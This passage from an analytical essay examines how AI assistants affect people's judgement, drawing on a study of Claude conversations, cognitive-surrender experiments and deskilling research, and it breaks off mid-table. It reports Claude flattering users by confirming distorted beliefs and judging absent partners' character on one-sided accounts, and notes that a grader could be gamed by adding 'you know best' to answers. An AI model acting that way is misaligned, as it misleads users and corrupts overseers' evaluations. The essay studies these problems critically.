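In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely objected to them. Conversations with distorted value judgements mostly stayed at the same level, with users returning for another judgement on the same situation, while those with distorted beliefs tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation.

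### Regret, ratings and the rise over time

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, a user had done something because of Claude and regretted it, often after sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They found no such case for value judgements. But a case counted only if the user adopted a value from Claude and then disowned it, which excludes users who stayed happy with the value, and the researchers could see only users who disowned it in the same conversation.

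The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of four other factors, as did the share of conversations with that potential that showed signs of actual distortion. The most common factor was vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which was severe in about one conversation in 300. According to Anthropic's post, severe emotional attachment to Claude occurred in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a superior, in one in 3,900.

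Part of this link may come from the method, because the same model rated everything from the same transcript and some remarks count towards more than one rating. For example, a user who says she trusts Claude's judgement above her own shows a sign of both authority projection and distorted value judgement.

Users' ratings depend on when they give them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of an actual distorted action or value judgement got far fewer. Those signs usually include regret, so the definition almost guarantees low ratings. The ratings from users who had apparently adopted a false belief are more informative. They were still above average, so they gave no sign that something had gone wrong.

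The preference for potentially disempowering conversations may also be weaker than it looks. Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings of these conversations with the average for October 2024 to November 2025. During that time, the thumbs-up share of all ratings rose from 76 to 84 percent, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common. A larger share of these conversations therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall.

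This rise appears in 563,612 rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. Moderate or severe potential increased most clearly from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. It rose within high-risk topics such as relationships and mental health, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the change took months.

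Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so that users complained about them less and personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated sample.

The researchers observed only conversations, so they could not see what people did afterwards or ask them about it later. They also did not compare Claude's advice with human advice. A friend who hears one side of a break-up may also call the absent partner toxic, and nobody knows whether friends do this more or less often than Claude.

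Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, whose models held the conversations, rated them and summarized them. The company has an interest in low rates, but it published an unflattering trend, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. Until someone does, it is unclear whether Claude is typical.

### Sycophancy or service

The general claim is about systems that meet their target, so it matters whether Claude was behaving as intended in these conversations. Where it distorted users' beliefs, for example by confirming their stories of persecution, it mostly was not. The distortion came most often from sycophantic agreement and rarely from outright invention. Less sycophancy would help these users, and Anthropic says its newer models are less sycophantic than its older ones.

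The value judgements are harder to classify. The rules exclude simple agreement, so these cases are not just flattery. But many of the verdicts concerned a partner or relative whom Claude knew only from the user's account of a quarrel, and Claude often took the user's side. Calling a husband a coward on that evidence is overconfident, whether or not the user wants to hear it. An accurate assistant would have said that it couldn't tell. That answer would have prevented many of these cases, and justifying it doesn't require deciding what agency is worth.

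Scripted messages are the closest example of an aligned system at work, since people asked for words to send and got them. Anthropic says that, in general, people voluntarily give up their judgement and Claude goes along with it, and concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, but it is a company's account of its own product, and it places much of the responsibility on users. The assistant wrote Joan's message without raising the question of what she wanted to say, though she hadn't asked it to skip that question.

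Another experiment in the paper shows how hard it can be to separate serving people from disempowering them. Developers train preference models to score answers by how much people would like them, then use the scores to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to help write 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Opus to identify the disempowering ones. Selecting the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Ordinary preference training may therefore do little to discourage such answers.

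In one of these prompts, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide for her because she can't think straight. In one answer, the assistant tells her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also tells her to eat, but adds that she knows her situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first answer higher. Opus classed that answer as disempowering, though it is hard to see what she lost by being told to eat.

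The researchers found that Opus sometimes judged the same advice differently because one version included a phrase such as "you know best". A developer could therefore improve its model's score by adding that phrase to every answer, without changing how people form their values.

The study is good evidence that sycophancy affects people's private judgements. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of an accurate assistant that gives people what they ask for, because the ratings don't separate those effects from the effects of flattery or unfounded confidence.

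### Experiments on changed opinions

Sharma and colleagues' observations can't establish that Claude changed anyone's mind. A woman who hears from Claude that her boyfriend is toxic may have been about to reach that conclusion herself. Randomized experiments can test whether AI systems change what people think, and several have found that they do.

The study closest to Joan's first exchange is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of an issue. Sharma and colleagues describe how this changed the opinions expressed in the finished texts, and would class the change as distorted action. Tomašev and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the writers' own views on policy also shifted.

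But the model in this experiment consistently favored one opinion. An assistant designed only to express Joan's wish might have no consistent slant, and its wording could move different people in different directions. An experiment that compared average opinions between groups would then find no effect, even if the assistant had influenced everyone.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied real conflicts between people. Sharma and colleagues report that talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take steps towards repair. This resembles what happened between Joan and Martin. Willingness to repair a relationship is closer to a value judgement than a policy view is, because it concerns what someone thinks the relationship is worth or what she owes the other person. But sycophancy is a failure of alignment,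 so the finding doesn't show what a more honest assistant would do.

Other experiments tested deliberate persuasion. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This effect was presumably good, which makes it a poor example of lost agency. If people changed their minds because the AI gave them accurate evidence, their judgement was working as it should.

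Two randomized trials from 2025 examined longer use: *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being* by Luettgau and colleagues, and a study of relationships between people and AI by Kirk and colleagues. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or wellbeing. If people follow advice that leaves them no better off, their willingness to follow it is poor evidence that it serves them. But wellbeing is a different outcome from values, since a person could be as happy at the end of a year as at the start and still care about different things.

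### A changed way of forming opinions

Even a trial that found people's values had changed would not show that they had become worse at forming them. Two men's belief in a conspiracy theory might fall by the same amount after they talk to an AI. The first examined the evidence it gave him, saw where he had gone wrong, and is now warier of similar theories. The second has learned to ask the AI which theories are true. A survey two months later would record the same result for both, although only the second now leaves part of his judgement to the AI.

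Joan might instead keep all her values over the year, including a strong sense of duty to her father, but start taking every new question to the assistant before she has an answer of her own. A measure of her opinions would show no change. This habit is close to what some researchers call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output as one's own judgement with little scrutiny.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users relied on Claude for everyday decisions. Some asked what to say before nearly every message to someone they were dating, or whether to shower or eat first. Moderate or severe reliance appeared in 3,850 conversations, and in about a quarter of these the user seemed to have nobody else to turn to. A single transcript can't show whether Claude made these users lose confidence in their own decisions or they came to Claude because they had already lost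 it.

A mistaken opinion is also easier to recover from than the loss of the habit of forming opinions. If Joan is only mistaken about Martin, she can change her mind when she learns that he was working nights. But if she no longer forms opinions before asking the assistant, she will take that news to it too, and ask what she should think of him now.

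## Telling support for thought from replacement of thought

An assistant supports a person's thinking when it helps her but leaves the evaluating to her, and replaces her thinking when it evaluates for her. For example, if Joan's assistant works out what a care home costs, she still has to decide whether the home is worth it. But if it tells her what to think of her brother Martin and she accepts its verdict, she has nothing left to decide. The distinction is hard to apply because one conversation often contains both kinds of help.

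How often someone uses AI does not show whether it supports or replaces their thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish her language and the other to generate her core argument. On his blog, Mark Carrigan calls the phrase "cognitive outsourcing" a verdict because it assumes that using the technology stops people from developing their own skills, when some uses may do that and others may not.

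### Offloading and surrender

Cognitive offloading means handing a bounded mental task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give calculators, GPS and the internet as everyday examples. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with cognitive surrender. In their account, a person who offloads begins to think about a problem, gets help from the AI, and then thinks further before she answers. A person who surrenders has at most a brief first impression before she gives the AI's answer as her own.

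Suppose two women ask an assistant whether to accept a job abroad, and both accept because it recommends the job. One notices that the assistant ignored her children's schooling, looks into the schools herself, and decides the recommendation is still right. The other reads the recommendation on a train and accepts the job before she gets off. Transcripts of their conversations with the assistant might look the same.

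Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system that is better than people at estimating risks may be the best choice. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. In their experiments, most people who consulted a faulty AI followed it.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard draws a similar line based on which abilities a person hands over. In an interview with his colleague Aaron James, he said that people use high-level "executive" abilities to coordinate the offloading of lower-level ones. These include the intellectual virtues, traits of good thinkers such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Pritchard holds that nobody can offload the executive abilities, because using technology to become smarter depends on them. A student who has an AI write her essay skips the reading, reasoning and arguing that would have developed her intellectual virtues.

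The two accounts can conflict. If a man copies a phone number from an AI without checking it, he shows no scrutiny but hands over only a low-level task. A woman who asks an AI which of her values should come first, and then carefully checks its answer for contradictions, shows plenty of scrutiny, but on Pritchard's account she may still have given up some of the work that matters most. His account seems more useful for questions of value, although his claim that executive abilities cannot be offloaded needs a careful reading. People can let an AI decide what they should think about, but his point is that this no longer makes them better thinkers.

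An answer about values also has more consequences than a phone number does. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases where people hand over a commitment that guides what they later do, infer and deliberate about. If Joan accepts that Martin avoids his responsibilities, she will read his next ten messages with that in mind.

### Competence and values within one domain

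A person can lose control of her thinking in one area of life and keep it in others, so Buijsman and colleagues study domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. It combines skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, with authentic value-formation, the capacity to form genuine values and preferences about it. A radiologist needs competence to recognize a tumour and values of her own to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary biopsy.

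Decision support can damage users' competence immediately if it gives no sign that it is failing. Anyone can see that a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has blurred a scan. AI systems usually fail without such signs, so users cannot tell when to question them instead of relying on them.

Competence can also decline over the years. In the research that Buijsman and colleagues review, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. People who have lost a skill are less able to recognize a bad recommendation.

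Damage to values is harder to detect. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a person must at least be able to notice a change in her values, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a biased model. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and only 30 percent when it did not. In another study they cite, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. These studies concern opinions and errors rather than values. Buijsman and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that repeated use could also change people's values without their noticing.

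Buijsman and colleagues object only to some losses of autonomy. If a programmer becomes worse at writing code alone but produces better programs with AI, she may have lost nothing important, because she still decides what the programs are for. The career student, however, has handed over the choice of what to do with her life. She has no higher-level choice through which to set the goals her assistant serves.

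### Who does the evaluating

The most direct test is to ask who weighs the considerations and reaches a verdict. This test works for two of Joan's exchanges. When the assistant lists types of care by price, Joan does the weighing, even if the order influences her. When the assistant tells her that her own health has to come first, it has done the weighing for her.

The test is less useful if the evaluation happens in stages. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses AI to reduce 250 applications to five or six. She does the last evaluation herself by interviewing the remaining candidates and choosing one, but the system has already rejected more than 240 people, perhaps in ways that conflict with her commitment to fairness. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes the person's role as shifting from originating options to selecting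 among them, and argues that this shift weakens the practice of deliberation. The student's assistant could likewise do most of the evaluating while leaving every final choice to her.

### Giving reasons and catching errors

If Martin asks why their father should move into a home and Joan can say only that the assistant recommended it, she probably hasn't thought about it much. Being able to give reasons afterwards is therefore some evidence that the assistant supported her thinking rather than replaced it. However, assistants usually give reasons with their answers, and Joan could repeat them fluently without having weighed them. Shaw and Nave include after-the-fact rationalization among the ways people reason with AI.

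People may also forget whose ideas they are defending. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants generated and developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they were significantly worse at remembering where ideas had come from when they had used AI, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. The reasons test can also fail people who judge well but cannot explain how, such as an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is getting worse before she can say why.

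Asking whether the person could notice and correct an error avoids some of these problems. If Joan mistypes a number at the pharmacy and her calculator shows a dose ten times too high, she will notice because she knows roughly what the dose should be. Someone who had only memorized an explanation of the calculation might not. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) compares an AI user to a manager with a junior employee. A manager who cannot tell whether the work is correct is only approving it, although she may still feel in charge.

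Noticing an error does not help someone who cannot act on it. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted to them, examines the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may spot the mistake at once, but according to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences.

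It is also unclear what counts as an error in a question of value. The student's assistant always predicts her satisfaction correctly, so she has no failed predictions to catch. She might still notice that satisfaction was the wrong thing to predict, but only if she has her own views about what matters.

### When the tool is gone

Taking a tool away can reveal a dependence that was hidden while the tool was in use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. On supervised questions that tested retention, the odds of a correct answer to a word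 problem fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. The study inferred AI use from these patterns rather than observing it directly, but the results suggest that some students finished their exercises without learning the material.

The same test gives absurd results for glasses, since a woman who can't read without them still does her own reading. The test also makes some harmless losses look serious. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* suggests that many people may now struggle to form mental maps of their surroundings because of GPS, but a man who gets lost without his phone still knows where he wanted to go. Cash and colleagues consider whether basic cognitive abilities might resist erosion better than specific skills, in which case losing one skill need not mean a general decline in thinking.

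The test can also miss real losses. If the student's assistant disappeared, she might struggle for two weeks and then think about her future perfectly well. But while she has the assistant, she does not use that ability, so it has no influence on how she lives.

### More options or fewer

Support often brings up possibilities a person had not considered, so one could check whether she considers more or fewer options. TIME (2026) reports research from the University of Chicago and the University of Toronto in which people analysed documents and argued critically. When they had enough time, those who used AI from the start did worse, partly because they narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the model's framing. Those who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. When time was short, however, using AI from the start improved performance.

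An assistant can widen a person's options without supporting her thinking. If it showed the student 200 careers ranked by predicted satisfaction, she might just take the top one. She would think more if she came up with four ideas herself and argued with her aunt about each. Options can also narrow for good reasons, as when her summer in the laboratory showed her that she didn't want to be a chemist.

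### Accepting the arrangement

One could also tell a person how an arrangement affects her and ask whether she endorses it. This resembles Christman's test for desires, but it applies to how she divides mental work with the assistant. It allows for people wanting different kinds of help. The programmer may not mind that her unaided coding is getting worse, because she cares about the finished program. Joan might be horrified to learn that for months she has not formed an opinion of her brother without asking the assistant first.

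But as with Nina's approval of her group, the arrangement may have produced the answer. At thirty, the student might learn what she has lost and feel only relief. Her answer would be better evidence if she gave it after several months without recommendations, but she could reasonably refuse to give them up, and it isn't obvious that anyone has the right to make her.

### Six kinds of help

The table applies the tests to typical uses of six kinds of help. The apology is one Joan might ask her assistant to write to Martin after learning that he was working nights. The questioner is a program that asks questions without giving answers.

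| Help | Who evaluates? | Can she give reasons? | Can she catch an error? | What if it is gone? | Her options | Would she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | She does | Usually | Often, by a rough estimate | Slower sums | Unchanged | Usually |
| Satellite navigation | She picks the destination, and it picks the route | Seldom for the route | Sometimes, if she knows the area | She may get lost | More destinations, fewer routes | Usually |
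| Ghost-written apology | The assistant, unless she rewrites it | She can repeat its words | Only if she knows what she did wrong | She must find her own words | Often one version | Perhaps not, if Martin asked who wrote it |
| Questioner | She does | Usually | Not if she lacks the facts | She keeps her own answer | Depends on the questions | Yes, unless she needed an answer |
| Human therapist | She does, if therapy goes well | Usually | She can disagree | She should cope better than before | Usually grow | Usually |
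| Career assistant | The student at first, the assistant later | She repeats its reasons | Not once she has no view of her own | She is at a loss | Shrink to what it recommends | Yes, but she already relies on it |

People often defend AI by comparing it to a calculator. *The calculator analogy* (2026) argues that the comparison holds in some ways but overlooks how differently the two affect learning. Buijsman and colleagues add that calculators are far more reliable and that their serious failures are easier to spot. They also note that children learn mental arithmetic without a calculator because doing so gives them a general understanding of numbers. By analogy, a seventeen-year-old who has never made a major decision may have more to lose from an AI assistant than a fifty-year-old who has made many.

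The apology differs from the sums because its value depends on how Joan arrives at it. Martin wants her to understand that she accused him unfairly. If she sends a perfect apology without thinking about what she did, he doesn't get what he wanted, even if he never finds out. But a draft could help her understand what she did, especially if she found it too grand and rewrote it.

Withholding answers is not always supportive. Adhikari suggests that systems could hide an answer and ask the user to recall or apply an idea first, but warns that too much friction could make AI less accessible. A parent with a feverish child needs to be told the right dose, not asked what she thinks it is. Questions can also steer people. If an AI asks Joan, "What will caring for him do to your health?", it leaves the evaluating to her but chooses what she evaluates.

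The tests need to cover a period of time, because a therapist's patient and a chatbot user might look equally dependent in their third week. The patient may depend heavily on her therapist for months, but Buijsman and colleagues observe that mental health professionals have a duty to help her recover her autonomy. They contrast this with Replika, a companion chatbot, some of whose users reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it.

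### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. They think a tool can be part of a person's mind if the person always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They add, less firmly, that the person must have consciously endorsed its contents in the past.

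If the student's assistant is part of her mind, the computation it runs in a data centre is part of her thinking and so cannot replace it.

The objection is right that removing a tool can be a poor test of someone's abilities. We shouldn't take away Otto's notebook and conclude that he remembers nothing, just as we shouldn't judge Inga's memory by how it works after a brain injury. The objection also shows that accepting an output without scrutiny is sometimes reasonable, since Otto couldn't rely on his notebook if he doubted every entry.

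But Otto wrote the entries himself, when he had reason to believe them. A new recommendation from the assistant contains a judgement that the student has never made. The notebook also records only where the museum is, and Otto decides whether to go. If it supplied his goals every morning, and he always followed them, it would be doing much more than his memory ever did.

Even if the assistant is part of the student's mind, she may not control it. Beth's love of work was in her head, but her dean's brainwashers had put it there. A company could change the student's assistant overnight without telling her. The think tank Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* repeats Chalmers's example of a stolen smartphone. People normally call this theft, but if the phone is part of the owner's mind, the thief has also injured the owner. So the extended mind thesis makes it more important to know who controls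 an assistant.

Pritchard, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, accepts that a process that extends outside the head can give a person knowledge, but argues that this applies to intellectual virtue only within limits. A critic could call the limit arbitrary, since an assistant that directed a woman's inquiries well for decades might seem to give her good judgement. Pritchard's view is more convincing for particular virtues. A program that reminds her to reread contracts may make her more careful, but one that rereads them all for her does not make her a careful person. Clark now recommends caution too. According to Adhikari, his 2025 article on generative AI calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own.

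Any test should treat people like Otto fairly. Joan's father might use a device that identifies his visitors and reminds him that he promised to ring his sister. A man who lost most of his speech in a stroke might type three words and have an AI turn them into a sentence. Adhikari mentions researchers who must publish in a second language, and cautions that broad warnings about AI may harm the people who benefit most from it. The test should compare what each person can do with the tool to what they could do without it, and by that standard these tools increase agency.

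The distinction between support and replacement still matters to these users. If the man types "home tired no", he might mean that he is too tired to go home or that he is tired of being at home. A program that chooses one meaning and speaks it aloud has answered for him. If it instead offers both and lets him choose, it restores some of the ability to communicate that he lost to the stroke.

### Priests, friends and books

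People have always taken values from others. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes Aristotle's view that people develop virtue in the city-state, and the philosopher Molefe's view that they realize their personhood through community. Someone who accepts this may see an AI assistant as just another source of values, perhaps better informed than a local priest.

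Much of this is true. Tom's love of Latin came from his teacher and is still his own, so the problem with the student's reliance can't be that a value came from outside. The distinction between support and replacement must apply equally to humans and AI. A priest who tells a woman whom to marry and punishes her doubts is evaluating for her. A patient assistant might be an improvement if she would otherwise have depended on him.

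Still, the older sources usually left people with more work to do. A book of philosophy has no advice about Martin, so Joan has to work out how its ideas apply to him. A friend can tell her what to think of him, but may be asleep, may disagree with her other friends, and may want Joan's advice next week. An assistant is available all night, answers questions about her exact situation and never needs her opinion. Joan therefore has fewer occasions to think for herself, though the assistant's answers are no worse for that.

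This comparison depends on what a person's life would otherwise be like. An assistant may give someone with no one else to talk to more practice in arguing than he would otherwise get. Developers could also design assistants that ask for the user's view first or present advisers who disagree. So the objection succeeds against the view that influence by a machine is bad in itself, but not against a concern about how much thinking the influence leaves to the person.

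### A working criterion

Help supports a person's thinking if her own judgment of the reasons can still change the answer, and if she remains able to judge reasons for herself after relying on the help. It replaces her thinking to the extent that she would accept whatever answer it gave.

The criterion matters most for questions about what to value and how to live. Joan can accept whatever total her calculator gives for a year of care, because she still has to decide whether the care is worth the money. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so the same assistant can support the student's thinking at eighteen and mostly replace it at thirty.

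To apply the criterion, one could withhold the assistant's recommendation and leave everything else in place. Otto would keep his notebook, the man who had the stroke his sentences, and the student her information about courses and salaries. One could then tell the student something new, such as that surgeons in her city rarely get home before their children are asleep, and ask how much that matters to her. The assistant has been supporting her thinking if she can consider this and perhaps change her plans, and replacing it if she can only wait for a new recommendation.

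Some cases remain undecided. A woman might review her past at twenty-five, conclude that she chooses badly, and decide after long thought to follow an assistant's advice for five years. She reached that decision by her own reasoning, but the assistant will supply all the answers that follow, and after five years she may be out of practice at judging whether to continue. An exhausted man may let an assistant make all his decisions for an evening and lose nothing, but nobody knows how many such evenings it takes to form a habit. A child has not yet developed the ability that the criterion is meant to protect, so applying it would require guessing how that ability would have developed without the assistant.

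Tools that restore a person's memory of his own values may be the hardest case. Suppose a man who was a vegetarian for forty years now asks for sausages at lunch. His device reminds him that he doesn't eat meat, and he puts down his fork. The device may have helped him act on a judgement he made carefully and then forgot, or it may have overruled his present wish for sausages, which is the only judgement he can make now.

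## What experiments show when AI does part of the thinking

Researchers have tested both conditions for supporting someone's thinking. Some studies gave people an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they went along with it. Others let people work with AI for weeks or months and then measured what they could do without it. Nearly all of these studies used tasks with right answers, such as puzzles, school mathematics and finding growths in the bowel.

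### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave tested for cognitive surrender in three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Their 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers to questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

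Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Another 238 people had the AI and got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, which is about 25 points above and 14 points below the group that worked alone (Shaw and Nave give 15 for the loss). They consulted the AI on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 percent of the time.

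Many participants counted in that last figure as following the AI would have made the same mistake without it. The AI's wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The 14-point fall is a better measure of the harm, although it includes questions on which people never opened the chat. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answer alone, so someone who worked on the problem and was convinced by the AI's explanation counts the same as someone who copied the answer. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the AI's accuracy affected people's accuracy, but weaker evidence about how little they thought.

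Participants with the AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average against 65 for those working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. Mitelut and colleagues argued that people can feel in control when they aren't, and participants here similarly felt they were right when they weren't.

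In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They did worse with or without the AI, and they still scored higher when its advice was accurate than when it was faulty. Participants under time pressure who consulted the AI at least twice got 71 percent right when the AI was accurate and 12 percent when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the other group. But they also did much better on the one question that each participant answered without the AI, which 64 percent of the paid group got right, compared with 42 percent of the unpaid group. When the AI was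 wrong, the paid group scored 45.5 percent, about 19 points below its unaided level, and the unpaid group scored 30.7 percent, about 12 points below. So payment and feedback improved people's reasoning generally, but there is no sign that they reduced how much the AI's wrong answers hurt people's scores. Since the paid group received both, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

People who trusted AI more were more affected by whether it was right. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or did better on a two-minute reasoning test, were less affected. Trust had the strongest link of the three, but these are correlations, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways.

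Shaw and Nave's results also support their view that surrender can be rational. Suppose the AI is right on a share p of the questions and people use it as they did in the first experiment. Access to it then changes their expected score by

25.2p − 14.3(1 − p) percentage points,

which is positive whenever p is above about 0.36. Even an assistant that was right only four times in ten would have improved their scores. If all that matters is the score on the day, people should use it. The calculation leaves out any effect on what they can do the next time they have to think without it.

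### Practice with and without the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured that effect in nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with one built to tutor, so it comes close to testing AI that replaces students' thinking against AI that supports it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints instead of direct answers.

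Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, and both helped during practice. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports improvements of 48 percent with GPT Base and 127 percent with GPT Tutor. After the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had practised with GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch".

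The trial shows that the same model can affect learning very differently depending on how developers set it up. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' material, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from withholding answers. GPT Tutor's large advantage during practice also disappeared when students worked alone, so the practice scores overstate its success.

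Outside experiments, students choose how to use AI, and many seem to use it to do their work for them. In 3.2 million records from the ALEKS mathematics platform, Rismanchian and colleagues found that the relative fall in time spent on word problems extended beyond college students to high school (31 percent) and middle school (9 percent), but they found no change in fifth grade. This fits the explanation that older students have more freedom to use AI. In a separate set of placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

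The evidence about what students learned is weaker. The 25 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the true fall could plausibly be from 2 to 44 percent. A 25 percent fall in the odds is also a smaller fall in the share of students who answer correctly. If 60 percent would otherwise have answered correctly, their odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Reducing those odds by a quarter gives 1.125, so about 53 percent would answer correctly.

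The odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent on unsupervised questions of the same kind. AI use is the most likely explanation, because a change in teaching or in the students probably wouldn't lower supervised scores while raising unsupervised ones. However, the study-time records and the placement tests cover different populations, so nobody can check whether the students who skipped exercises were the ones who failed questions. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

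The Turkish trial shows a causal effect in one school over four sessions, and the ALEKS records suggest that something similar is happening on a large scale. Together they are good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers they were supposed to work out. They also fit the general claim about agency better than Shaw and Nave's planted errors do, because a student who asks for a solution and gets one has received what she wanted.

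Rismanchian and colleagues describe three randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI assistance improved people's mathematics and reading while they had it. Afterwards, they gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. For the career student, losing some algebra matters less than losing the patience to find out what she likes. If people also became less persistent at trying out a job or a subject, AI could affect their values without ever giving them advice. But people who give up sooner on a problem set may not give up sooner on a whole subject, such as chemistry.

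### Doctors without the AI

AI may prevent schoolchildren from learning skills, but professionals already have theirs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others.

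The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In a three-month period afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

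Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

The examinations that doctors did with the AI are another reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3 percent of these, compared with 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance. But if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it. Perhaps they became less careful even when using it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

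The doctors in Poland also never stopped using AI, since they still had it on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took it away. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Instead of adenomas, they counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

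| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
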